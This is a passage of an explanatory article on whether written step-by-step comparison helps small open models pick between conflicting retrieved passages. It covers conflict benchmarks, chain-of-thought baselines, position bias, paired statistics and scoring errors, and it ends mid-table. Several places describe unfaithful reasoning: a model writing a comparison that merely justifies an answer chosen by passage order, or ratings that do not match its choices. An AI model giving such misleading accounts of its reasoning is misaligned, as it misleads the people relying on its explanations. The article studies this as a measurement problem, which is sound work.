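# Does step-by-step comparison help small open models choose between conflicting answers?

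## Choosing between two conflicting answers

A language model often answers questions from documents that a search system has fetched and put into its prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). These documents can conflict because some are out of date, concern a different person with the same name, or are wrong. The model must then choose between two or more answers, each supported by some of the text. A natural approach is to have it write out a comparison of the answers before it picks one. Whether this makes a small, freely downloadable model more accurate has to be tested, and the result depends in good part on what the documents contain.

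Suppose someone asks when the town library closes on Fridays, and one web page gives 6 pm while another gives 8 pm. A careful reader would look for a date on each page, check which page belongs to the library, and notice if the 8 pm page mentions new summer hours. A careless reader would take whichever page came first or was longer, though either reader might get the right answer.

### The task and its terms

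Each question q has two conflicting answers, A1 and A2, supported by passages C1 and C2 respectively. Exactly one answer is correct. The model receives all five items and picks A1 or A2, and its accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. A *candidate answer* is an answer together with its passage (A1 with C1, or A2 with C2). *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the goal in much the same way, as excluding the misleading evidence and inferring the correct answer.

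Many real disagreements don't fit this format. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,781 cases into six types. Three of the types (differences of perspective, differences in level of detail, and texts about different things with the same name) call for a balanced summary because they have no single correct answer. The other three (misinformation, changes over time and faulty inference) do have one, so they fit the format.

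A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the sources available to a model support different answers to the same question. In a *conflict between passages*, the disagreeing sources are both in the prompt, like the two library pages. In a *conflict with memory*, a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The two can overlap, since the model may have learned one of the passages' answers in training. Much of the older research tests a single passage against memory, and its results only partly apply to the two-passage task.

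*Chain-of-thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A *reasoning trace* is the text of that reasoning, which an experimenter can store, cut, edit or replace. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. An unfaithful model might write that the second page is more recent when it picked that page because it came last. Reasoning is *decorative* if removing or changing it would not change the answer. To measure what the trace contributes, an experimenter also needs the model's score without a trace, and can get it by asking for the answer alone or by stopping the model after a few words.

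A *small open model* has weights that anyone can download and roughly 1 to 35 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are typical, while Llama2-70B is open but too large.

Two scores are common when a model answers in its own words. *Exact match* (EM) is the share of questions on which the answer, or set of answers, is identical to the reference. *F1* gives partial credit, from 0 to 1, by combining precision (how much of the output is right) with recall (how much of the reference the output covers): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Otto Preminger" and the model writes "Preminger", EM is 0. At the word level, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is about 0.67.

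### How researchers make test conflicts

To score a model's choice, researchers need pairs of passages with conflicting answers and a record of which answer is correct. Such pairs are hard to find, so most researchers create at least one passage in each pair.

The simplest method edits an existing passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) started with a question q, its answer a, and a passage c that contains a. Software selected the cases where a was a person, date, number, organisation or place, then replaced every a in c with another entity a′, producing an edited passage c′ that supports a′ as the answer. In the edited passage for a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the country declares war on Taiwan in April 1917.

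They varied the replacement in four ways:

- an entity of the same type from the same dataset;
- an entity of the same type with a chosen level of popularity on Wikipedia;
- an entity of the wrong type, such as the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven;
- another name for the original answer, which creates no conflict and serves as a control.

Longpre and colleagues then graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind by hand. They judged 98% of the untouched passages fluent, 84% of the same-type swaps from the dataset, and 16% of the wrong-type swaps, which they had meant to be nonsense.

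When a false passage is made by swapping one answer for another, the rest of the passage still fits the old answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence saying that London, as the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. They instructed ChatGPT to rely on the passage, but it still answered Washington D.C. A model that compares the answers in writing could notice this kind of mismatch, but doing so is of little use against a false page that somebody wrote as a whole.

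The scoring also doesn't suit the two-passage task. Longpre and colleagues counted the substituted answer, a′, as correct because they wanted to know whether a model answers from the passage or from its training. They reported a *memorization ratio*, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. A low ratio means the model followed the passage, which in this case is false. To use this data for the two-passage task, a researcher has to show the model c and c′ together and count the original answer, a, as correct.

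Xie and colleagues instead had a model write the false passage from scratch. They used questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about single facts, and StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They first asked each model a question with no documents, and kept its answer and the background text it wrote in support. Next they changed the answer, for instance to another entity of the same type, and told ChatGPT to write a passage supporting the new one. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checked that each passage supported its answer. A hand check of 200 of its verdicts found 99% right. Finally, they showed each model its own background text and dropped the question if the model now gave a different answer, because they took the change as a sign that the memory was not firm. Between 2.3% and 16.6% of the PopQA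 cases failed this last check, depending on the model.

The remaining questions formed a separate dataset for each model, from 3,787 PopQA questions for Vicuna-33B to 9,544 for GPT-4, and researchers have since used this material for training as well as testing. One pair has a sensible paragraph supporting Paris as the capital of the Kingdom of France and an opposing paragraph supporting Néma, a town in Mauritania, which mentions an official government website and a royal palace. In other pairs, the model's answer from memory is the false one. For example, one model's answer for the producer of the film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, while the opposing passage correctly names Otto Preminger.

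These passages are coherent, and models follow them. With two of them in the prompt and nothing supporting the other answer, Llama2-7B had a memorization ratio of only 2.6% on PopQA. They are artificial in a different way, because one chatbot wrote all the opposing passages in the same assertive tone, and every sentence supports the planted answer. The "memory" passages are also specific to one model, so reusing them with a newer model does not test that model's memory.

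The remaining option is to collect real documents. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tests models on six question-answering datasets, first without documents. It keeps only the questions where the model's wrong answer contradicts the document, then supplies the document. Llama2-7B stuck to its wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, far less often than the swap experiments had suggested. It did so 4 to 11 percentage points more often when the wrong answer also appeared in the document. For example, a model that first names Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show may keep that answer when given a document in which Coldplay headlined and Beyoncé was a guest.

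That study uses genuine documents, but its setup is still artificial because each prompt contains only one document, which is always right. A model that believed everything it read would do very well. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) comes closer to the two-passage task. It pairs real web paragraphs that support opposite answers to contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and presents each pair in both orders. Nobody knows the correct answer to many of these questions, so the data can show which paragraph a model favours but not whether its choice is correct. Human annotators can supply the missing labels for some web conflicts, but this costs money.

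### What a comparison could use

A comparison can help only by finding something that distinguishes the true passage from the false one. Some distinguishing features are much more useful than others.

One basis for choosing is the model's own memory. Memory doesn't help with the library's closing time, and a small model's memory may be poor on obscure facts generally. Xie and colleagues found that Llama2-7B answered 24.1% of PopQA questions correctly without documents, while GPT-4, a larger closed model, answered 50.8% correctly. Newer models will score differently, but any model that relies on its memory will choose wrongly when one passage gives the answer it remembers and the other gives the correct answer, as with *The Cardinal*.

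Dates and sources are everyday clues to which answer is right. Yang and colleagues attached explicit dates to conflicting statements and found that cases involving time were the easiest of their three reasoning types, with accuracy up to 68.0% for the closed model GPT-5. Sources are trickier. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and events, and attributed the tables to invented sources. The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. This preference raises accuracy only if governments are right more often in the test being used. If a prompt or training makes a model rely more on official sources where the source has no bearing on the truth, the result is a *preference shift*, meaning that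 the model trusts a different kind of source but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A passage may also contradict itself. For example, the text of a library page may list the closing time as 8 pm while its table of hours lists 6 pm. Entity swaps produce many such clues.

The most obvious use for step-by-step writing is on questions that no single passage settles, where the reader has to combine several. If the question is whether the library is open at 7 pm on a particular holiday, one page may have the usual hours and another the holiday rule. Yang and colleagues found this type the hardest. Llama 3.1-8B scored 24.8%, and the best model, the closed Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 44.3%. Some of these questions have more than two possible labels, so random guessing would not average 50%.

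With three or more passages, models can use agreement between passages as evidence, and they do respond to it. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, Llama2-7B's memorization ratio on PopQA was 34.6% when one passage in three supported the remembered answer and 83.7% when two did. Agreement is useful evidence if the sources are independent. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models take independence into account by showing them the same table twice under one social media user's name, against a conflicting table from a government source. The repetition shifted the models towards the user's answer almost as strongly as two separate tables from two different users did. When a single table carried both users' names, the models mostly chose the government's answer. They appear to have been influenced by how many times the text appeared, which a written comparison could in principle correct.

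The last kind of clue is one that the test's builders left by accident. If ChatGPT wrote every false passage and people wrote every true one, a model can score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by generating their false scientific evidence in the style of the original. Schuster and colleagues used tables instead of prose. Even a table could contain traces of editing, for example if a round budget figure is no longer round after the researcher changes it by some percentage. A model that relies on such traces scores higher on the test but would lose that gain on documents from other sources.

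### Why reasoning cannot beat 50% without a clue

If a set of pairs has none of these clues, and the correct answer is A1 in half the cases and A2 in the other half, no amount of reasoning can raise expected accuracy above 50%.

The proof is short. Call everything in the prompt X and everything the model learned in training M. The model produces its reasoning trace from X, M and some random sampling, and produces its final answer from those and the trace. To say that nothing separates the passages is to say that, given X and M, the probability that A1 is correct is exactly 1/2. The random sampling has no connection with the truth. Suppose that on some prompt the model picks A1 with probability r. Its chance of being right is

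r × 1/2 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = 1/2

whatever r is. A long trace may change r, and may make the model sound much surer of itself, but r drops out of the sum.

The correct passage needs to come first in half of the test pairs. If it came first in 70% of them, a model that always picked the first passage would score 70% without reading either. Chance also affects scores on a small test. With 100 balanced pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a score of 58% is weak evidence that the model does better than guessing.

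The same reasoning limits accuracy on mixed test sets. Let p be the probability, given X and M, that A1 is correct. The best strategy is to pick the likelier answer, and its accuracy is the average of max(p, 1 − p). If 40% of pairs contain a decisive clue and the rest contain none, the maximum accuracy is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 70%. A model that scores 62% without chain-of-thought can therefore gain at most 8 percentage points from it. Only new information, such as results from another search, can raise that maximum.

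Schuster and colleagues designed pairs that offer almost no clues about which answer is correct. Each pair describes the same fictional entity in two tables that differ in a single, equally plausible value. Without source labels, a model has no basis for choosing, so the sensible response is to decline. When the researchers added that option, most of the smaller models hardly ever chose it. Llama 3.1-8B assigned it an average probability of 1.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 2.0%, although Qwen2.5-32B assigned it 59.4%.

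### Reasons to expect a gain, and reasons to doubt it

When the pairs do contain a clue, writing things out may help partly because a model can mix up names, dates and figures from two passages in one prompt. If it first lists the closing time each page gives, when the page appeared and who published it, it can use that list to choose. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) offers some early evidence for this from a related task, in which the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say whether a passage conflicted with its existing knowledge. Without reasoning, it found only 14% of the conflicts, for an F1 of 0.251; with chain-of-thought, it found 64%, and F1 rose to 0.779. When the model had to judge whether the conflict affected the particular fact in question, chain-of-thought raised F1 only from 0.242 to 0.519. Both tests also measure noticing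 a conflict, which is a good deal easier than resolving one.

Writing out a comparison might also help a model use its stored knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that models use less of their stored knowledge when the prompt contains a passage, even if the question requires both. On questions about invented biological species, Llama 3.1-8B answered "unknown" 18% of the time with no passage and 59% with a relevant but incomplete one. Telling the model that the passage was insufficient and that it should also use its own knowledge lowered this to 34%. The paper also tested telling models to state their own knowledge first, which is close to what a written comparison would do. Its stronger instructions recovered some of the lost knowledge, but far from all of it. However, the models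 used chain-of-thought throughout, so reasoning had not recovered this knowledge without an explicit instruction to use it.

One argument against step-by-step comparison is that models prefer one answer before they have compared anything. In the two-passage tests of Xie and colleagues, Llama2-7B tended to prefer the later passage. Changing only the order raised its memorization ratio on PopQA from 33% when the passage matching its memory came first to 83% when it came second. Yang and colleagues found the opposite preference, for earlier evidence, in summaries by Llama 3.1-8B. A model with such a bias can easily write a paragraph that looks like a comparison but supports the answer it already prefers. Its stated judgements may also not match its choices. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was on a five-point scale, the ratings had little relation to which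 paragraphs the same models picked when they had to choose.

A comparison may also favor whichever passage gives the model more to write about. Wan and colleagues found that a single opening sentence saying that the text was about the question made a paragraph win noticeably more often, while scientific references and similar marks of quality did little or even hurt. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) took passages that contradicted a model's memory and added explanations of why the new answer was right. The explanations lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 48.5% to 28.1% when the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. This is indirect evidence about chain-of-thought, because the model did not write the explanations itself. Still, a model that copies a passage's reasons into its own trace repeats them, and Sun and colleagues found that simply repeating a passage also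 increased reliance on it.

Their main result is that the harm a conflict does depends on the task. They held the facts constant and changed only what the model had to do with them. Models could copy out the sentence that answers the question almost as well when the passage contradicted their memory. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer strictly from the passage, its accuracy dropped from 78.8% with an agreeing passage to 47.2% with a plausible contradicting one. When it had to answer strictly from memory, its accuracy dropped from 82.8% to 48.5%. The closed GPT-5.2 fell further on the memory task, from 89.2% to 33.7%, but recovered to 71.8% when the contradicting passage was implausible. The same added explanation that hurt Qwen2.5-7B on the memory task raised its accuracy on the passage task from 47.2% to 57.4%. Choosing between two passages differs from both tasks because the model isn't told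 which source to believe. A technique that only makes the model rely more on the text in its prompt gives it no way to decide between two passages in that prompt.

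## How to measure what reasoning adds

To measure what a written comparison adds, a researcher can run a model on the same questions with and without chain-of-thought. The *gain* is accuracy with chain-of-thought minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. Getting a direct answer is hard because many models write out some reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Their "direct" answers therefore already include some of the reasoning whose effect the researcher wants to measure.

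Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. They first looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing before its direct answer. They then tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, in three conditions:

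- **Chain-of-thought.** The prompt tells the model to think step by step before it answers.
- **Requested baseline.** The prompt asks for the final answer only, without any working, but the model is free to write more.
- **Forced baseline.** The researchers write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stop the model after at most 16 tokens (word pieces, which together make a few words).

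One of their questions asks which number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. With chain-of-thought, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 correctly answered 3/2 in 218 tokens. In the requested baseline, it still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached 3/2 in 84 tokens. In the forced baseline, it incorrectly answered "10 × 3/2" in 12 tokens.

The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages). The forced baseline allowed 64 tokens on HotpotQA because some of its answers are long names. Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change accuracy, so the researchers ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results.

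### How often models reason unasked

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, and define *w* as the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Averaged across models, *w* was 43% on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer may just restate the question without any reasoning. A language model checked 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step that the question did not already state. It found one in 44% of the long answers on BIG-Bench Hard, 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

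Stricter instructions only partly prevent models from showing their working. On GSM8K, every answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it forbade showing any working "under any circumstances".

Models may do less unrequested reasoning when they can see the possible answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) took a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and changed only how the prompt asked for the answer. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reasoned explicitly in 90% of its replies when it had to produce the number itself, 87% when it chose from a list, and 37% when it only had to say whether a proposed number was right. The two-passage task also shows the model its options, so it may lead to less unrequested reasoning than open-ended mathematics. But 37% is still a lot, so a researcher would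 need to count how many replies contain reasoning.

### What the choice of baseline changes

Long requested answers are more accurate, as expected if many of them contain reasoning. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. When a model reasons a lot in its requested baseline, comparing that baseline with chain-of-thought therefore understates how much the model benefits from reasoning.

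The choice of baseline changes which models appear to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains within each pair of models, with 406 pairs from 29 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, and 378 pairs from 28 models on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five (83 pairs on GSM8K, 84 on MATH-500 and 68 on BIG-Bench Hard). Switching between two random templates under the same baseline reversed the order in only 4% to 8% of pairs.

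Some general claims about reasoning also depend on the baseline, including the claim that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues checked this claim in eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, it held in seven series under the requested baseline and four under the forced baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one. On GSM8K, showing a model five solved examples with bare answers lowered its score by 5.67 points under the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 under the forced one. The examples had nearly stopped the unrequested reasoning, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%.

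If a researcher has only forced-baseline results, w offers a rough way to convert them. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F accuracy in the forced baseline and R accuracy in the requested baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

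The right-hand side is the *corrected gain*, an estimate of the gain over the requested baseline. The correction can be large, as it was for Qwen4-Max, a closed flagship model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 it gained 16.0 points over its forced baseline. It gave long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for the final answer only, so its corrected gain is 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7. The model was already writing plenty of reasoning in that baseline, so the small gain doesn't show that it hardly needs written reasoning.

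The correction is easy to compute because it needs only the lengths of the answers, but its assumption is crude. In the median model, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed only 47% of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy. Ranking models by corrected gain still reduced misordered pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The forced baseline leaves no room for reasoning and barely reacts to the wording of the request, but starting a model's reply for it can change the answer in other ways. In the experiments by Lei and colleagues, prefilling the opening of the answer lowered accuracy by 51 points on open-ended questions and by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, compared with switching the reasoning mode off. Lost reasoning could explain much of the 51-point drop but little of the 9-point drop, because a plain instruction to answer without reasoning cut explicit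 reasoning on yes-or-no questions to 0.12% of replies and barely changed accuracy. Starting the reply can also raise accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% with requested answers, which rarely included any working, and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply.

The right baseline depends on the question. The requested baseline suits someone who now tells a model to "give only the answer" and is deciding whether to ask for a comparison instead. Someone testing whether written reasoning has any effect should also look at the forced baseline, though it is an imperfect control. Experiments that remove or swap a reasoning trace test that effect more directly.

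### The benchmark closest to reading passages

HotpotQA is the closest of the four benchmarks to choosing between documents. Each question comes with ten passages, and the model has to find the relevant ones and combine them. The median gain from chain-of-thought was only 0.7 points over the forced baseline and 1.6 over the requested one, compared with 43.6 and 31.0 on MATH-500 under the same lenient scoring.

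The order of 84 of the 406 pairs of models (21%) still depended on the baseline, but nearly every model gained close to nothing, so tiny differences decided the order. With six larger models added, 133 pairs had gains that differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, and only 4 of those pairs changed order.

The correction failed on HotpotQA. Ariel and colleagues had predicted that long answers would account for at least half of the variation across models in the gap between the two baselines. With a cutoff of 64 tokens, long answers accounted for 2%. Answer length was a poor sign of reasoning. Only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and a cutoff of 64 tokens missed 87% of the answers that did. Like HotpotQA, studies of conflicting passages often ask for names and dates, so someone needs to read a sample of the direct answers instead of just measuring their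 length.

HotpotQA's passages aren't built to contradict each other, so these results don't show that a written comparison fails on passages that do. But the results suggest that gains on reading tasks may be far smaller than those in mathematics, and detecting a small gain requires a large, careful test.

### A test for conflicting answers

A sound test of the two-passage task would run each model in all three conditions on the same questions. The forced baseline is easy to build here because there are only two answers. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) used a strict version in which the model writes nothing. It tested six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with two contradictory web pages. Whichever of YES and NO had the higher probability of being the model's next word counted as its answer.

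The pairs must also be balanced for length and any other feature unrelated to which passage is correct. For example, the correct passage should be the longer one in half the pairs. Otherwise, chain-of-thought can seem to help just by strengthening a fixed preference, such as one for longer passages.

Position bias needs a stronger safeguard, because models often favour whichever passage comes first or last. The researcher can show every pair twice, once in each order, and report both the ordinary accuracy averaged over the two orders and the share of pairs the model gets right in both. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge pairs of audio clips, calls the second score consistent accuracy.

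Consider a model that always picks the first passage. When the correct passage comes first, it is right, and when the same passage comes second, it is wrong. Every pair therefore gives it one right answer and one wrong answer. It scores 50% on average and 0% when it must be right in both orders. Other simple strategies score differently:

| Strategy | Average accuracy | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
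| Always pick the first passage | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Always pick the longer passage (lengths balanced) | 50% | 50% |
| Find a real clue in 40% of pairs, otherwise pick the first passage | 70% | 40% |

The table also shows why the stricter score isn't enough by itself. Suppose a model always picks the first passage when it answers directly, but always picks the longer one after writing a comparison. Its score for being right in both orders rises from 0% to 50%, but its average accuracy stays at 50%, which shows that it still picks the true passage no more often than chance.

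On real data, average accuracy can be well above the share of questions a model gets right in both orders. Han and colleagues tested six models, which averaged 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second, and changed their answer in 18.6% of cases when the order changed. On a yes-or-no question, a model that changes its answer is right in exactly one of the two orders. The share right in both orders is therefore (82.5 + 71.4 − 18.6) / 2, or about 68%, while average accuracy is 77%.

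Showing a pair in both orders, or running a question under several prompt templates, makes the score for each question steadier but doesn't add independent questions to the sample. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas that also uses both orders, counts each pair once and warns that counting the orders separately would double the apparent sample size.

### Is the gain larger than chance?

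In this invented example, a model judges 500 pairs of answers under one baseline and again with chain-of-thought. A pair counts as right only if the model chooses the correct answer in both orders. Chain-of-thought changes 90 pairs from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, and the other 360 stay the same.

The gain is (90 − 50) / 500, or 8 points. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, let b be the number of questions that got worse, c the number that got better and n the total. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in several languages, gives the standard error for this kind of paired comparison:

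SE = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

With these numbers, the standard error is √(140 − 1600/500) / 500, or about 0.0234 (2.34 points). The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 8 ± 4.6, which runs from about 3.4 to 12.6 points. The interval excludes zero fairly comfortably, but it is too wide to show whether the gain is modest or big.

The calculation pairs the two scores for each question, since both conditions use the same questions. Suppose accuracy rose from 60% to 68%. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 500 questions would give an interval of about 2.1 to 13.9 percentage points for the gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that pairing narrows the interval when the two sets of scores are correlated, which they usually are because some questions are hard under any prompt.

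McNemar's test asks whether the improvements outnumber the losses by more than luck would explain. It ignores the 360 questions that didn't change. If chain-of-thought made no difference on balance, each of the 140 changed answers would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 140 tosses of a fair coin. One would expect about 70 improvements, with a standard deviation of √140 / 2, or 5.9. The 90 improvements are 20 more than expected, or 3.4 standard deviations. The test statistic is the square of that number, and there is a shortcut for it:

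(c − b)² / (b + c) = 40² / 140 ≈ 11.4

Statisticians compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. By chance alone, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more would occur less than once in a thousand tests. If the 140 changes had instead split 75 to 65, the gain would have been 2 points, the statistic 0.7 and the interval −2.6 to 6.6, which is no real evidence of a gain.

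The version of the test matters when few answers change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The "exact" version and the version with a continuity correction were too cautious and missed real differences. The paper recommends the "mid-p" version, a small adjustment to the exact one, and also accepts the simple formula above if slightly too many false alarms are tolerable. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact version below 25 changed answers and the continuity correction above that, although the paper advises against both. In the example with 140 changes, the choice hardly matters because the continuity correction only lowers the statistic from 11.4 to 10.9.

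A gain as small as the 0.7 points on HotpotQA would need a much bigger test. If 28% of answers changed, as in the example, the test would need about 22,000 questions for the interval around that gain to exclude zero. Few conflict datasets are that large, so "no significant gain" on a few hundred questions often means only that the test was too small.

These calculations also assume that the researcher chose the comparison prompt in advance. Trying ten prompts and reporting only the best one tends to overstate the gain, because that prompt may have scored well partly by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt using one set of questions and measuring the gain on another.

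### The cost in tokens

A gain has to be worth its price. In the question about dividing 10 by 2/3, chain-of-thought took 218 tokens, about 18 times as many as the forced answer but only 2.6 times as many as the requested one. If those lengths were typical of the invented example, chain-of-thought would use 206 extra tokens per question over the forced baseline, or 103,000 over 500 questions. With 40 more right answers than before, that comes to about 2,600 tokens for each one. The same gain over the requested baseline would cost about 1,700 tokens per extra right answer, because the model was already writing so much. (This counts one order of the passages. The second order is an expense of the test that a deployed system doesn't have to pay.)

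Length limits can also distort the measured gain. Ariel and colleagues capped requested answers at 1,024 tokens and chain-of-thought answers at 3,072, and counted any answer that the cap cut off as wrong. They also ran eight models with their built-in reasoning mode on and a cap of 30,720 tokens, which was still too low for some of them. On GSM8K, the cap cut off 42% of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's answers, and the model's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 96.3% with ordinary chain-of-thought. Without the share of cut-off answers, these accuracies would look like strong evidence that more reasoning hurts.

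### Errors in scoring

Scoring errors can create a false gain or hide a real one, especially if they are more common in one condition than in the other. *CLEV* (2025), a study of automatic scoring for free-form answers, found that exact match almost never accepted a wrong answer (0% to 0.7%). But its false rejection rates were 17.0% to 34.7%, mostly because the model had worded a right answer differently from the reference.

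On HotpotQA, formatting errors lowered scores in the requested baseline but not in the forced one. When asked for an answer, some models copied the placeholder from the instructions or left their answer outside the required box. Forced answers avoided this because the researchers had already written the opening of the box. Under strict scoring, the models averaged 41.8% in the requested baseline and 51.5% in the forced baseline. When Ariel and colleagues also accepted right answers in the wrong format, the requested average rose to 49.3%, the forced average stayed at 51.5%, and the number of reordered pairs fell from 142 to 84. So a good part of the apparent disagreement between the baselines came from formatting rather than reasoning.

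Looser matching causes the opposite problem. Many scorers accept a reply if it contains the correct answer anywhere. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that this gives credit to "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Edward Hopper. The flaw is especially bad for the two-passage task, because a written comparison normally mentions both answers, so the scorer could mark nearly every comparison correct. It's much safer to have the model end with a fixed label for its choice and to score only that label.

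Some researchers have another language model judge whether each answer is right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the judge's mistakes bias the result. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average report

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

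If a judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, a true rise in accuracy from 60% to 68% appears as a rise from 66% to 70.8%, a gain of 4.8 points instead of 8. Researchers can correct this bias by using a sample graded by people to measure the share of wrong answers the judge rejects (q₀) and the share of right answers it accepts (q₁). The corrected accuracy is θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), where p is the share of all answers the judge accepts.

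That works only if the judge makes the same mistakes in both conditions, and a fluent comparison might well lead it to accept more wrong answers. Suppose true accuracy is 60% with and without chain-of-thought, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers in both conditions. If it also accepts 30% of wrong direct answers and 40% of wrong answers that come with reasoning, measured accuracy will be 66% without reasoning and 70% with it, even though reasoning made no difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found similarly uneven errors between two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as q₀ + q₁ − 1 (1 is perfect, 0 is useless), was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could even make the worse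 model look better. The two-passage task has only two possible answers, and the researcher knows which is right, so a test that asks for a fixed label doesn't need a judge.

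## Prompting an untrained model to compare the answers

The easiest way to get a written comparison is to ask for one, which takes a longer prompt but no training. In the most direct test of this approach, asking for a comparison mostly changed which kind of source a small open model followed. A prompt designed for comparing answers even made two small models less accurate overall.

### A benchmark of passages against facts

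In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Tianzhe Zhao and colleagues built ConflictQA, a benchmark in which text disagrees with a *knowledge graph*. This is a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). Xie and colleagues built a different dataset, also called ConflictQA, in which a passage conflicts with a model's memory.

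Zhao and colleagues took questions with verified answers from two older collections and built the evidence in four steps:

1. They searched the knowledge graph for triples that link the subject of the question to the right answer, and kept only those that three human experts all judged valid.
2. They took the opening paragraph of the answer's Wikipedia page. GPT-4o, a closed model, added any fact from the triples that the paragraph lacked.
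3. GPT-4o proposed plausible wrong answers, as many as there were right ones, and the researchers swapped them into the triples.
4. GPT-4o wrote Wikipedia-style text from the false triples.

Each question then appears twice, once with a false triple and true text, and once with false text and a true triple. Either source alone is enough to answer the 802 single-source questions, while the 430 two-source questions need a fact from each.

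The pairs contain few clues about which source is right. A false triple differs from a true one only in its answer. A model may remember the right answer, as it might for Nixon. It could also pick up on accidental differences in style, since GPT-4o wrote the false texts from scratch while the true ones started out on Wikipedia.

### Direct answers

The researchers first asked 12 models for the answer alone, though some replies may have included reasoning anyway. The prompt warned that the sources might conflict. Each score is an average over two orders of the evidence.

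These are the small open models' exact-match scores on the single-source questions, in percent. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | No conflict | False triple | False text | Average of the two conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
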